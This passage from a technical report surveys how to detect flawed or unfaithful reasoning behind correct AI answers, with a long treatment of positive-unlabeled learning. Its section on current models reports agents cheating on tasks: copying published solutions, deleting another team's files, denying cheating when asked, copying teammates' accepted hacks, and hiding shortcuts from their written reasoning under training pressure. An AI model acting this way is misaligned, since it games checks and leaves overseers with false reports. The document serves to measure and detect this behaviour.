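A correct answer is also poor evidence that a trace is faithful. For each step in a trace, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) identifies the earlier steps that logically support it and measures how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on other earlier steps. If step 5 follows from steps 2 and 4, but the model's prediction of step 5 also depends on step 1, the trace leaves out part of what the model relied on. The unfaithful share is D₁ / D, where D is the total dependence on earlier steps and D₁ is the part outside the logical support.

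Liu and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems and questions that require several facts, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was correct, but was consistently linked to the model's uncertainty. An outcome check therefore reveals little about whether the reasoning is faithful. The result does not directly cover copied hints, because the study measures dependence between steps and takes the prompt as given.

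Barez and colleagues argue that a written trace is never enough to show how a model reached its answer, so any such claim needs separate verification. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools. They classify such cases as detectable only by examining the model's internals, because the text can be entirely coherent. They still recommend traces for communication and monitoring, and they acknowledge other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

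Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that the written reasoning affected Gemma-2-9B's answers more on tasks where the model was less accurate. They took traces that had led to correct answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the written steps determine the answer, the error should lead to a wrong answer. It did in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

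On grade-school mathematics, the model silently ignored the error and still gave the right answer in 94.5% of continuations. This figure is less reliable than the others because how often the judging model classified an error as silently ignored rather than corrected depended heavily on the instructions it was given.

The two positions are compatible, because Jia and Mu test whether the text influences the answer and do not claim that it describes the computation inside the model. Their result still complicates the idea of a shortcut. A model that adds two small numbers without needing its written steps has an unfaithful trace, but few people would call that cheating. A developer has to decide whether such a trace counts as flawed before anyone can label it.

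### Cheating by current models

Most of these experiments used small models and planted hints. Audits of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) show how often larger models take shortcuts that nobody planted. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 traces individually. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The contamination rate, meaning the share of passes that involved cheating, was therefore 37.1%. When models cheated, they had often looked up a published solution.

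Earlier audits of a similar benchmark found far less. Kouremetis cites 0.3% of all logs in an audit by the US standards agency NIST and 3.4% of successful traces in another. The audits covered different models, and NIST warns that its figures count only the cases its tool detected, so it may have missed some.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Researchers who read the models' reasoning also missed some cases.

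*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer models. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes acts such as deleting another team's files to free up disk space. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). These rates are shares of all runs, not of successful ones, so they are not contamination rates.

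The same model can also cheat at very different rates in different circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six leading models working in teams. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A class prior estimated from agents working alone could therefore be badly wrong for the same agents in a team.

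Training can also change how much of the cheating appears in the text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

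If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there would have been 126 by the end. Shortcuts not mentioned in the written reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, but mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so a reviewer who labeled the outputs by reading them would have recorded a slight improvement.

### Labels that a reader cannot supply

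In the example of 1,000 solutions, 150 of the 600 correct outputs were flawed and 450 were sound. Suppose that 45 of the 450 were copied from a hint, but their text is indistinguishable from honest work. The true contamination rate is 195 / 600, or 32.5%, but a perfect reader would still report 25%.

A classifier that reads only the text can do no better than that reader. If it flags no sound outputs, its recall on the correct answers is at most 150 / 195 ≈ 0.77, and its AUROC on them is at most about 0.88. A classifier that reached these limits would get a perfect score against the reader's labels. In general, if a given text comes from a shortcut with probability η, any verdict based on the text alone is wrong with probability at least min(η, 1 − η). Hiring more readers would not help, because they would all approve the same 45 outputs.

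The limit on how many shortcuts a detector can catch from the written reasoning is higher when shortcuts leave clues in the text, such as invented arithmetic or a mention of the hint. This limit is hard to measure for a particular model because doing so requires true labels.

Those labels have to come from something other than the trace. One option is to build shortcuts into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable cheats to a set of coding and command-line tasks so that a program can check whether an agent used one. Efroni chose this approach because human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. The labels are reliable for the planted cheats, but an agent that uses a different loophole will still appear honest. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations could in principle detect shortcuts that the text doesn't show, but it also needs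 some examples whose true labels are known.

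## Training on labeled flaws and unlabeled correct outputs

Even when flaws are visible in the text, an outcome check provides no examples of reasoning known to be sound. PU learning can still train a classifier on the 400 wrong answers and 600 correct ones in the running example, but it requires an assumption about which flaws get labeled.

The usual assumption is selected completely at random (SCAR), which means that every flawed output is equally likely to carry a label. For an output x, let y = 1 if the reasoning is flawed and y = 0 if it is sound. Let s = 1 if the output carries a label and s = 0 if it does not. Sound outputs never carry labels. SCAR adds that

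Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1) = c,

where c is the label frequency, 0.73 in the example. In other words, every flawed solution has a 73% chance of ending in a wrong answer, whatever the flaw is. This is doubtful, because some errors change the final answer much more often than others, but most PU methods rely on it.

### Correcting the naive classifier's scores

Suppose the developer trains an ordinary classifier to tell the 400 wrong answers from the 600 correct ones. Its score h(x) estimates Pr(s = 1 | x), the probability that an output carries a label. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to convert this score into the probability of a flaw. Since only flawed outputs carry labels,

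h(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) × Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = Pr(y = 1 | x) × c.

Dividing both sides by c gives Pr(y = 1 | x) = h(x) / c. With c = 0.73, a score of 0.40 means the probability of flawed reasoning is 0.40 / 0.73 ≈ 0.55.

That figure is for a fresh solution whose answer nobody has checked. If the answer is known to be correct, the probability is lower. Out of 100 solutions with a score of 0.40, about 55 are flawed and 40 have wrong answers. The other 60 have correct answers, and 15 of those are flawed, which gives 15 / 60 = 0.25. The general formula is

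Pr(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = [(1 − c) / c] × [h(x) / (1 − h(x))].

| Naive score | Probability of a flaw, answer unchecked | Probability of a flaw, answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Both probabilities rise with the naive score, so under SCAR the naive classifier ranks outputs correctly and has the same AUROC as the corrected one, but its threshold is wrong. To flag every output that is more likely flawed than sound, the developer needs a cutoff of 0.36 for unchecked solutions and 0.57 for solutions with correct answers. The usual cutoff of 0.50 flags too few unchecked solutions and too many with correct answers. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that training a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled examples gives an optimal classifier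 under mild conditions, but that performance measured on such data is biased.

The formula also implies that no score can exceed c, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A classifier that computes the answer itself breaks this limit. It gives wrong answers scores near 1, which become "probabilities" of about 1.4 when divided by 0.73. The correction therefore makes sense only if the classifier cannot determine from its input whether the answer is right. The scores must also be well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the outputs with a score of 0.40 are labeled. Elkan and Noto note that logistic regression usually provides such scores, while many other methods need an extra adjustment step.

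The corrected probabilities can also serve as weights for training a second classifier. Each labeled flaw counts as one flawed example, and each unlabeled output enters the training set twice, once as flawed and once as sound. If an unlabeled output has a 0.25 probability of being flawed, the flawed copy gets a weight of 0.25 and the sound copy gets 0.75.

Elkan and Noto tested both methods on protein records, using 2,453 from a specialized database as labeled positives and 4,906 from a general database as unlabeled examples. In earlier work, they had found by hand that 348 of the unlabeled records also belonged in the specialized database. They compared their methods with training on the true labels and with the biased SVM, an older method that searches for the best penalties for errors on labeled and unlabeled examples.

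| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Naive classifier, corrected scores | 0.950 | 0.931 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Weighted unlabeled examples | 0.957 | 0.942 | 0.990 | 2 |
| Biased SVM | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 621 |

The hidden positives barely hurt the ranking, as the theory predicts. But this was a fairly easy test, because only 7% of the unlabeled records were positive, whereas Ding and colleagues found flaws in 20% to 40% of correct answers. Small differences in these scores can still matter in practice. An expert willing to read 100 irrelevant records would miss 9.6% of the relevant ones with the biased SVM and 7.6% with weighted examples.

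### Measuring the loss without sound examples

Another approach is to change what the classifier minimizes during training. A classifier normally minimizes its risk, which is its average loss over all outputs. For each output, there is one loss for failing to flag it and another for flagging it. Let M be the average loss for failing to flag flawed outputs, B the average loss for flagging sound ones, and π the class prior. The risk is

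R = πM + (1 − π)B.

The developer can estimate M from the labeled flaws but has no sound examples from which to estimate B. However, the developer can calculate U, the average loss for flagging outputs in general, from a random sample of unlabeled outputs. Since the sample is a mixture,

U = πA + (1 − π)B,

where A is the average loss for flagging flawed outputs, which the labeled flaws also provide. Solving for (1 − π)B and substituting it into the risk gives

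R = πM − πA + U.

The U term treats every output as sound, so it penalizes the classifier even for flagging flawed ones. Subtracting πA removes that penalty, and adding πM penalizes the classifier for missing flaws.

For example, suppose that each mistake has a loss of 1, that 55% of outputs are flawed (π = 0.55), and that a classifier flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Its true error rate is 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.155, and it flags 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 48.5% of all outputs. The formula gives the same error rate, 0.11 − 0.44 + 0.485 = 0.155, without using any outputs labeled sound.

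du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived an early version of this formula. When each mistake costs 1, M + A = 1, because the classifier either flags an output or doesn't, and the risk becomes 2πM + U − π. The developer can then use ordinary training software with different penalties for labeled and unlabeled examples.

The shorter formula fails for losses where M + A is not constant, such as the hinge loss, which is common in support vector machines. The hinge loss adds a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident about flawed outputs, so a classifier that separates the two classes perfectly may not have the lowest score. Du Plessis and colleagues demonstrated this by training classifiers to separate handwritten 0s from each of the other digits in turn. When 90% of the unlabeled digits were positive, the hinge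 loss gave error rates of about 10%, roughly the same as classifying every digit as positive. A loss with a constant sum gave error rates between 1.4% and 8.9%.

Their follow-up, *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), removed the bias without requiring a constant sum. The resulting method, known as the unbiased risk estimator (uPU), keeps all three terms. For simple models and suitable losses, it also makes the training problem convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum.

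### Why the estimated risk goes negative

The true risk is never negative, but the unbiased estimate can be. Consider the logistic loss, where z is the classifier's raw score. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for failing to flag an output and ln(1 + eᶻ) for flagging it. The first minus the second is exactly −z, so the estimated risk becomes

−π × (average z on labeled flaws) + (average of ln(1 + eᶻ) on unlabeled outputs).

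A large neural network can memorize which training examples carry labels. If it gives every labeled flaw a score of 10 and every unlabeled output a score of −10, the estimated risk with π = 0.55 is about −5.5. Doubling the scores to 20 and −20 lowers it to about −11. Training can keep lowering the estimate this way indefinitely, but the network only learns which outputs were labeled. A simple model is less able to do this because it cannot separate individual labeled flaws from very similar unlabeled ones.

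Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, traced the problem to U − πA. This difference estimates (1 − π)B, the loss on sound outputs, which cannot be negative. They therefore replaced it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

R = πM + max(0, U − πA).

This non-negative estimator, known as nnPU, is slightly too high on average because it rounds some values up. Kiryo and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. Their training algorithm goes a little further than the formula:

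1. Set the class prior π, a tolerance β for negative values and a factor γ between 0 and 1. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1.
2. Shuffle the labeled flaws and the unlabeled outputs, and divide them into small batches that contain some of each.
3. For each batch, calculate r = U − πA.
4. If r is at least −β, update the network to reduce the full three-term risk.
5. If r is below −β, update the network to increase r instead, with the step size multiplied by γ. This undoes some of the memorization.
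6. Reshuffle and repeat until training ends.

Kiryo and colleagues compared the two estimators by training a small network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the unbiased estimator, the training risk fell below zero, and the risk on new digits stopped falling and then rose. The non-negative estimator did not have this problem, and by the end of training it also had a lower risk on new digits than ordinary training on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

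They then trained deeper networks on four data sets of images, text and numerical features, with 1,000 labeled positives each. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four. The non-negative estimator beat ordinary training on three and roughly matched it on the fourth. However, ordinary training had only about 250 to 560 negative examples per data set, so the result does not mean that unlabeled data is better than a large set of true labels.

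A theoretical comparison that Kiryo and colleagues cite from earlier work gives a sense of the tradeoff. Under certain conditions, PU learning is likely to beat ordinary training if

π / √n_F + 1 / √n_U < (1 − π) / √n_S,

where n_F, n_U and n_S are the numbers of labeled flaws, unlabeled outputs and verified sound outputs. With π = 0.55, 400 labeled flaws and 1,000 unlabeled outputs, this holds only if the developer has fewer than 58 verified sound outputs. Even with unlimited unlabeled data, the limit is only about 268. These numbers come from comparing upper bounds on the error, so they are rough, but they suggest that a few hundred careful human reviews could be worth more than any amount of unlabeled data.

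Both estimators need a value for π, which the developer usually has to estimate. Kiryo and colleagues tested the non-negative estimator with values up to 20% too low or too high. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and on three of the four data sets, a value 10% or 20% too high worked at least as well as the true one. The researchers suggest that a higher value triggers the protection against overfitting more often.

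The method can fail completely if the estimate of the class prior is much too low. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that if the estimate is at most half the true value, the formula no longer penalizes missed flaws at all. This could easily happen with correct answers. On MATH, Gemini found flaws in 30% of the correct solutions that Mang and colleagues collected, while people found flaws in 14%. If Gemini was right, a developer who used the human figure as the class prior for those solutions would have an estimate just under half the true value.

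### One batch or two separate samples

The formula R = πM − πA + U requires the unlabeled outputs to be a random sample of all outputs, including those with wrong answers. This is the two-sample setting, where the labeled flaws come from one collection and the unlabeled outputs from another. For example, a developer might have flawed solutions from past audits and a new sample of unchecked solutions.

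Splitting one batch by answer correctness creates the one-sample setting instead. The 400 labeled flaws come from the same 1,000 solutions, so the flawed share falls from 0.55 in the original batch to 0.25 in the remaining 600. If the developer calculates U from the 600 but keeps π = 0.55, the formula subtracts far more flawed outputs than the 600 contain.

For example, the classifier that flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones flags 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5% of the correct-answer solutions. Its estimated error rate is therefore 0.11 − 0.44 + 0.275 = −0.055 instead of 0.155, and more data would not correct this.

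Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, a benchmark study that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, give the corrected risk for the one-sample setting:

R = πM − (1 − c)πA + (1 − cπ)U′,

where U′ is the average loss for flagging the outputs that remain unlabeled. In the example, the weights are 0.55 on M, −0.15 on A and 0.60 on U′. The −0.15 has a simple interpretation. The 600 correct outputs are 60% of the data, and 150 of them are flawed, which is 15% of the data. Treating all 600 as sound wrongly penalizes the classifier for flagging those 150, and the negative term cancels that penalty.

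| What the developer does | Weight on M | Weight on A | Weight on U′ | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the two-sample formula to the split batch | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.00 | −0.055 | 0.155 |
| Uses the corrected formula | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.60 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Measures errors on correct outputs only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The last row is for a developer who only wants to find flaws behind correct answers. The 600 outputs are then the whole population of interest, and the two-sample formula works if the developer sets π to 0.25. It is a mistake to combine the class prior of one population with unlabeled data from another.

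This mistake can be especially harmful with the non-negative estimator. For the same classifier, the term that should measure the loss on sound outputs is 0.275 − 0.44 = −0.165. The algorithm would treat this negative value as overfitting and undo good updates. At 80% recall, the term would reach zero only if the classifier flagged 32% of sound outputs.

The correction is easy to implement. Wang, Wu and colleagues add the labeled examples back to the unlabeled batch when calculating the loss on unlabeled data, which restores the original mixture. Equivalently, one can count each wrong answer as flawed with weight 1.375 and as sound with weight −0.375, and each correct answer as sound with weight 1. Bekker and Davis had already published a more general version of this weighting in their 2020 survey, and warn that some training software cannot handle negative weights.

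The mismatch is much smaller when few flaws are labeled. For example, setting aside 30 caught cheats lowers the flawed share of the correct outputs only from 0.25 to 0.21.

### Picking out reliably sound outputs

Some methods avoid negative weights by looking for unlabeled outputs that are almost certainly sound. They then train an ordinary classifier on these and the labeled flaws. Elkan and Noto point out that this amounts to giving every unlabeled output a weight of either 0 or 1. Bekker and Davis describe several ways to make the selection:

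- **Spy.** The developer hides some labeled flaws among the unlabeled outputs and trains a classifier that treats the whole mixture as sound. Any unlabeled output that scores lower than every hidden flaw counts as reliably sound.
- **1-DNF.** The developer looks for features that are more common in the labeled flaws than in the unlabeled outputs. An output with none of these features counts as reliably sound.
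- **Rocchio.** The developer builds an average profile of each group, based on word frequencies, and selects the unlabeled outputs that are closer to the unlabeled profile.

Many of these methods then repeat the process. The new classifier labels more outputs as sound, and these join the training set for the next round. One method stops when the classifier misclassifies more than 5% of the labeled flaws as sound.

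Spy's cutoff may be unreliable if the developer hides only a few flaws, and 1-DNF can find so many suspicious features that hardly any outputs qualify as sound. Spy could also fail badly if the classifier can detect wrong answers. Suppose the developer hides 40 of the 400 wrong answers among the 600 correct ones. The classifier would give all 40 high scores, which would set the cutoff so high that most of the 150 correct answers with flawed reasoning would fall below it and count as sound.

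These methods assume that flawed and sound outputs look clearly different and that similar outputs usually belong to the same class. Bekker and Davis recommend them when the classes are far apart, because the methods then tolerate departures from SCAR better than the risk estimators do. When the classes are close together, Bekker and Davis expect SCAR-based methods to work better.

Flawed mathematical solutions probably vary in how closely they resemble sound ones. A solution full of contradictions looks quite different from a sound one, but a solution that omits a check for whether x is zero may differ by a single line. Selection would tend to leave out borderline cases, so the classifier would train on few examples of the flaws that are hardest to spot.

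### Comparing the algorithms

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared 17 PU algorithms on four data sets: CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (photographs), USPS (handwritten digits) and Letter (printed letters described by 16 numerical features). They split the classes of each data set into positive and negative groups in two ways. They used the one-sample setting and ran methods designed for two samples both with and without the correction.

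The table shows accuracy on the photographs, where guessing would give about 50%. For methods with a correction, it shows accuracy before and after the correction. The researchers chose each method's settings without using true labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, first grouping | CIFAR-10, second grouping | ImageNette, first grouping | ImageNette, second grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU (2015) | 80.2 → 85.9 | 66.2 → 77.2 | 71.1 → 75.0 | 60.4 → 72.6 |
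| nnPU (2017) | 82.0 → 85.5 | 74.3 → 77.7 | 75.6 → 76.5 | 69.8 → 74.4 |
| PUSB (2019) | 81.5 → 86.2 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 72.7 → 76.4 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| VPU (2020) | 84.9 → 86.4 | 77.0 → 77.7 | 56.4 → 77.5 | 70.4 → 76.3 |
| Dist-PU (2022) | 81.6 → 87.1 | 73.5 → 72.6 | 70.4 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 60.4 |
| CVIR (2021) | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 |
| P³MIX-C (2022) | 86.4 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.2 |

Corrected Dist-PU, corrected PUSB, P³MIX-C and CVIR each had the highest accuracy in one of the four columns, although P³MIX-C led CVIR by only 0.03 percentage points. Dist-PU, which pushes the predicted share of positives toward the true share, was the most accurate in the first column but far behind in the last.

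The early methods did well once corrected. Corrected nnPU was within 2.3 points of the best method in every column, and the correction improved uPU by 4 to 12 points. Without it, the methods designed for two samples got worse as the number of labeled positives increased, because removing more positives changed the remaining mixture more. A developer would probably gain more from identifying the right setting than from choosing the newest algorithm.

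Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the correction consistently improves these methods, but their results include exceptions. Dist-PU's score fell by 0.9 points in one column and 3.5 in another, although its results varied widely between runs. The correction also did not always improve the ranking. For nnPU, AUROC fell slightly in all four columns when the researchers chose settings by estimated accuracy, but rose in three of the four when they chose settings by estimated AUROC.

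The correction seems to have mostly moved nnPU's threshold. On the first version of CIFAR-10, nnPU's precision rose from 77% to 84% and its recall fell from 91% to 88%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the uncorrected algorithm pushed the classifier to flag too many sound outputs.

None of these data sets contains written reasoning. The researchers also chose the labeled positives at random, so SCAR held by design. The results could be quite different for flaws that a developer labels because they led to wrong answers. The two classes in the photograph tests were also about equal in size, while some kinds of cheating are rare. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses this imbalance with a new loss for unequal classes and for positives that are hard to tell from negatives, but it still builds on the unbiased and non-negative estimators.

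## Estimating the share of flaws and the classifier's errors without true labels

The risk estimators and corrected thresholds all need the class prior. The counts of wrong and correct answers are consistent with many values of the prior, and Bekker and Davis point out that the rest of the PU data do not determine it either.

Suppose the developer sorts the 1,000 solutions by how their traces look, and that SCAR holds, so wrong and correct answers have the same mix of flaws. The developer cannot see the two middle columns of counts.

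| Kind of trace | Wrong answers | Correct, flawed | Correct, sound | All correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps contradict each other | 160 (40%) | 60 | 0 | 60 (10%) |
| A step is missing | 160 (40%) | 60 | 90 | 150 (25%) |
| No visible fault | 80 (20%) | 30 | 360 | 390 (65%) |

The last column fits the true count of 150 flawed outputs among the correct ones. It would fit equally well if only 60 were flawed (24, 24 and 12 of the three kinds) and the other 540 were sound, 36 of them with contradictions.

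To write this generally, let p be the density of flawed outputs, n the density of sound ones and u the density of the unlabeled set. Then u = αp + (1 − α)n, where α is the flawed share of the unlabeled set, here the contamination rate. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) shows that one can always move part of the flawed distribution into the sound one. For any smaller share α′,

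u = α′p + (1 − α′)n′, where n′ = [(α − α′)p + (1 − α)n] / (1 − α′).

The data do put an upper limit on the rate of flawed reasoning among outputs with correct answers. A rate of 30% is too high because it would mean 180 flawed outputs, 72 of them with contradictions, and only 60 outputs with correct answers contain a contradiction.

### The smallest ratio

The usual way out is to assume irreducibility, which means that the sound distribution is not itself a mixture containing the flawed one. In practice, some flawed traces must look like nothing a sound trace could be. Dividing the mixture formula by p gives

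u / p = α + (1 − α)(n / p).

The last term cannot be negative, so the ratio u / p is never below α. If some flawed outputs look a certain way but sound ones never do, n / p is zero for outputs that look that way, and the ratio equals α. In that case, the contamination rate is the smallest ratio of unlabeled to labeled density. In the table, the ratios are 10/40 = 0.25, 25/40 ≈ 0.63 and 65/20 = 3.25, and the smallest is the true rate.

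This estimate includes the 30 flawed outputs with no visible fault, although nobody could identify them individually. They are included only because 20% of the labeled flaws also have no visible fault, so the estimate would be biased if the labeled flaws weren't representative of all flaws.

Irreducibility is the weakest of the assumptions that Bekker and Davis list for identifying the class prior. The strongest is that flawed and sound outputs never look alike. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) describes an intermediate assumption, in which n / p reaches zero for some set of flawed outputs. Under plain irreducibility, the ratio might only approach zero in increasingly rare traces, and an estimate could need an enormous amount of data to converge.

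Even the weak version is doubtful for reasoning traces, because a model may contradict itself, then notice and correct the mistake, and the resulting trace could still be sound. If 18 of the 450 sound outputs contained a contradiction, 78 of the 600 correct outputs would have one, and the smallest ratio would be 13/40, or 32.5% instead of 25%.

### Best Bin Estimation

Real traces do not come in three tidy kinds, and nobody can estimate the density of long texts directly. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, replace each output with a single score from a classifier. Their method, Best Bin Estimation, works as follows:

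1. Train a classifier to separate labeled flaws from unlabeled outputs, and hold some of each back.
2. Score the held-out outputs.
3. For each threshold t, find the share of labeled flaws that score at least t and the share of unlabeled outputs that do. Divide the second by the first.
4. Add a penalty for sampling error, which grows as fewer labeled flaws remain above the threshold. Without it, the smallest ratio would often come from a handful of lucky examples.
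5. Choose the threshold with the lowest total, and report its ratio without the penalty.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses the method to estimate the prevalence of the positive class.

Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true share if some threshold has flawed outputs above it but no sound ones. If some sound outputs are also above the threshold, the estimate tends to be too high, by up to (1 − α) times the fraction of sound outputs above it divided by the fraction of flawed outputs above it. The example with self-corrected contradictions has the same upward error.

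They tested the method on data where half the unlabeled examples were positive. Its estimate of that share was off by an average of 0.011 on film reviews, 0.091 on a set of photographs split into two groups of classes, and 0.176 on photographs of cats and dogs. These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training. A second version, which doesn't need true labels for this, alternates between estimating the share, discarding that share of the unlabeled examples (those that look most like positives), and retraining on the rest. This reduced the errors to 0.008, 0.026 and 0.078. With a simpler network on the first set of photographs, however, the alternating version did worse than the basic one, with an error of 0.225 compared with 0.177.

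Too much training also spoils the basic estimate, because a large network starts to memorize which examples are unlabeled. The failure is worse if the classifier works out the final answer, because it then scores every wrong answer above every correct one. At some threshold, many labeled flaws but no unlabeled outputs score higher, so the ratio is zero and the developer would conclude that no correct answer rests on flawed reasoning.

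Small data sets also make the estimated share of flaws imprecise. Suppose the developer holds back 200 wrong answers and 300 correct ones, and 40% of the labeled flaws score above the best threshold. Ordinary sampling error is then about 10 percentage points either way, even if every assumption holds. Garg and colleagues prove a bound that covers all thresholds at once, which in this case is about 26 points at 90% confidence.

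### How a wrong estimate moves the threshold

Errors of this size matter because the estimate determines the cutoff. For an output with a correct answer, the right cutoff on the naive classifier's score is c / (2 − c), where c is the label frequency. With 400 wrong answers and 600 correct ones, this equals 1 / (1 + 3α). The table shows what happens when the true contamination rate is 25% but the developer assumes a different rate.

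| Estimated contamination rate | Implied label frequency | Cutoff | Actual chance of a flaw at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.77 | No output scores this high |
| 15% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 83% |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 50% |
| 32.5% | 0.67 | 0.51 | 38% |
| 40% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 31% |

If the estimate is 10%, the classifier flags nothing, because under SCAR no score can exceed the true label frequency of 0.73. This happens whenever the estimate is less than half the true rate. Overestimates do less damage here, but they still make the classifier flag many outputs that are probably sound.

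### Checking a random sample

The developer can avoid most of these assumptions by reading a random sample of the correct outputs and counting the flaws. To estimate a rate α to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the number of checks is about

1.96² × α(1 − α) / e².

Estimating a rate of 25% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 checks. If the developer cares only about the 600 correct outputs at hand, about 195 checks are enough, because they cover about a third of the set.

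For common flaws, having reviewers check a sample of solutions is hard to improve on. A few hundred checks give a narrower margin of error than Best Bin Estimation did in the example above, and they require neither SCAR nor irreducibility. The estimate is only as good as the reviewers' judgment, and the sample has to be random, because reviewers who skip the longest solutions would probably get too low a figure.

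Rare flaws take more checks to measure. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 checks, which would find only about 15 flawed outputs. A developer who only wants to rule out a high rate needs fewer. If 300 random checks find no flaws, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

### Scoring a classifier without sound examples

The developer also needs to know how well the classifier works, and ordinary accuracy requires examples of both classes. Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend two substitutes for choosing between classifiers. Proxy accuracy is

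2π × (share of labeled flaws flagged) + (share of all outputs not flagged),

where π is the class prior. Under SCAR, this equals the true accuracy plus π, so the classifier with the higher expected proxy accuracy is also the more accurate one. For example, the earlier classifier that flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones leaves 51.5% of all outputs unflagged. Its proxy accuracy is 2 × 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.515 = 1.395. Subtracting 0.55 gives its true accuracy, 0.845.

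A small error in π can change which classifier the developer chooses. Suppose a second classifier flags 95% of flawed outputs and 30% of sound ones. Its true accuracy (0.838) and proxy accuracy (1.388) are both slightly lower than the first classifier's. If the developer mistakenly believes that π is 0.60, the proxy accuracies become 1.475 for the first classifier and 1.483 for the second, so the developer picks the second even though it is less accurate.

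Proxy AUROC does not need the class prior. It is the probability that a random labeled flaw scores higher than a random unlabeled output, with ties counting as half. In the example, this means the classifier's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones. With probability α, the unlabeled output is itself flawed, and under SCAR the comparison is then a coin toss. Therefore

proxy AUROC = 0.5α + (1 − α) × true AUROC.

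With 25% contamination, a perfect flaw detector has a proxy AUROC of 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.80. The proxy still ranks the two correctly, but a developer who reads 0.80 as the true figure will underrate the classifier. Recovering the true AUROC requires knowing the contamination rate. A proxy score of 0.80 would mean a true AUROC of 0.83 at 10% contamination and 1.00 at 40%.

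A proxy AUROC can also be too high. If an audit has put contamination near 25% but a classifier tells wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.97, it must be using something other than the flaws that both groups share. It may well be working out the answers. Choosing the classifier with the highest proxy AUROC would then favor one that checks answers over one that detects flawed reasoning.

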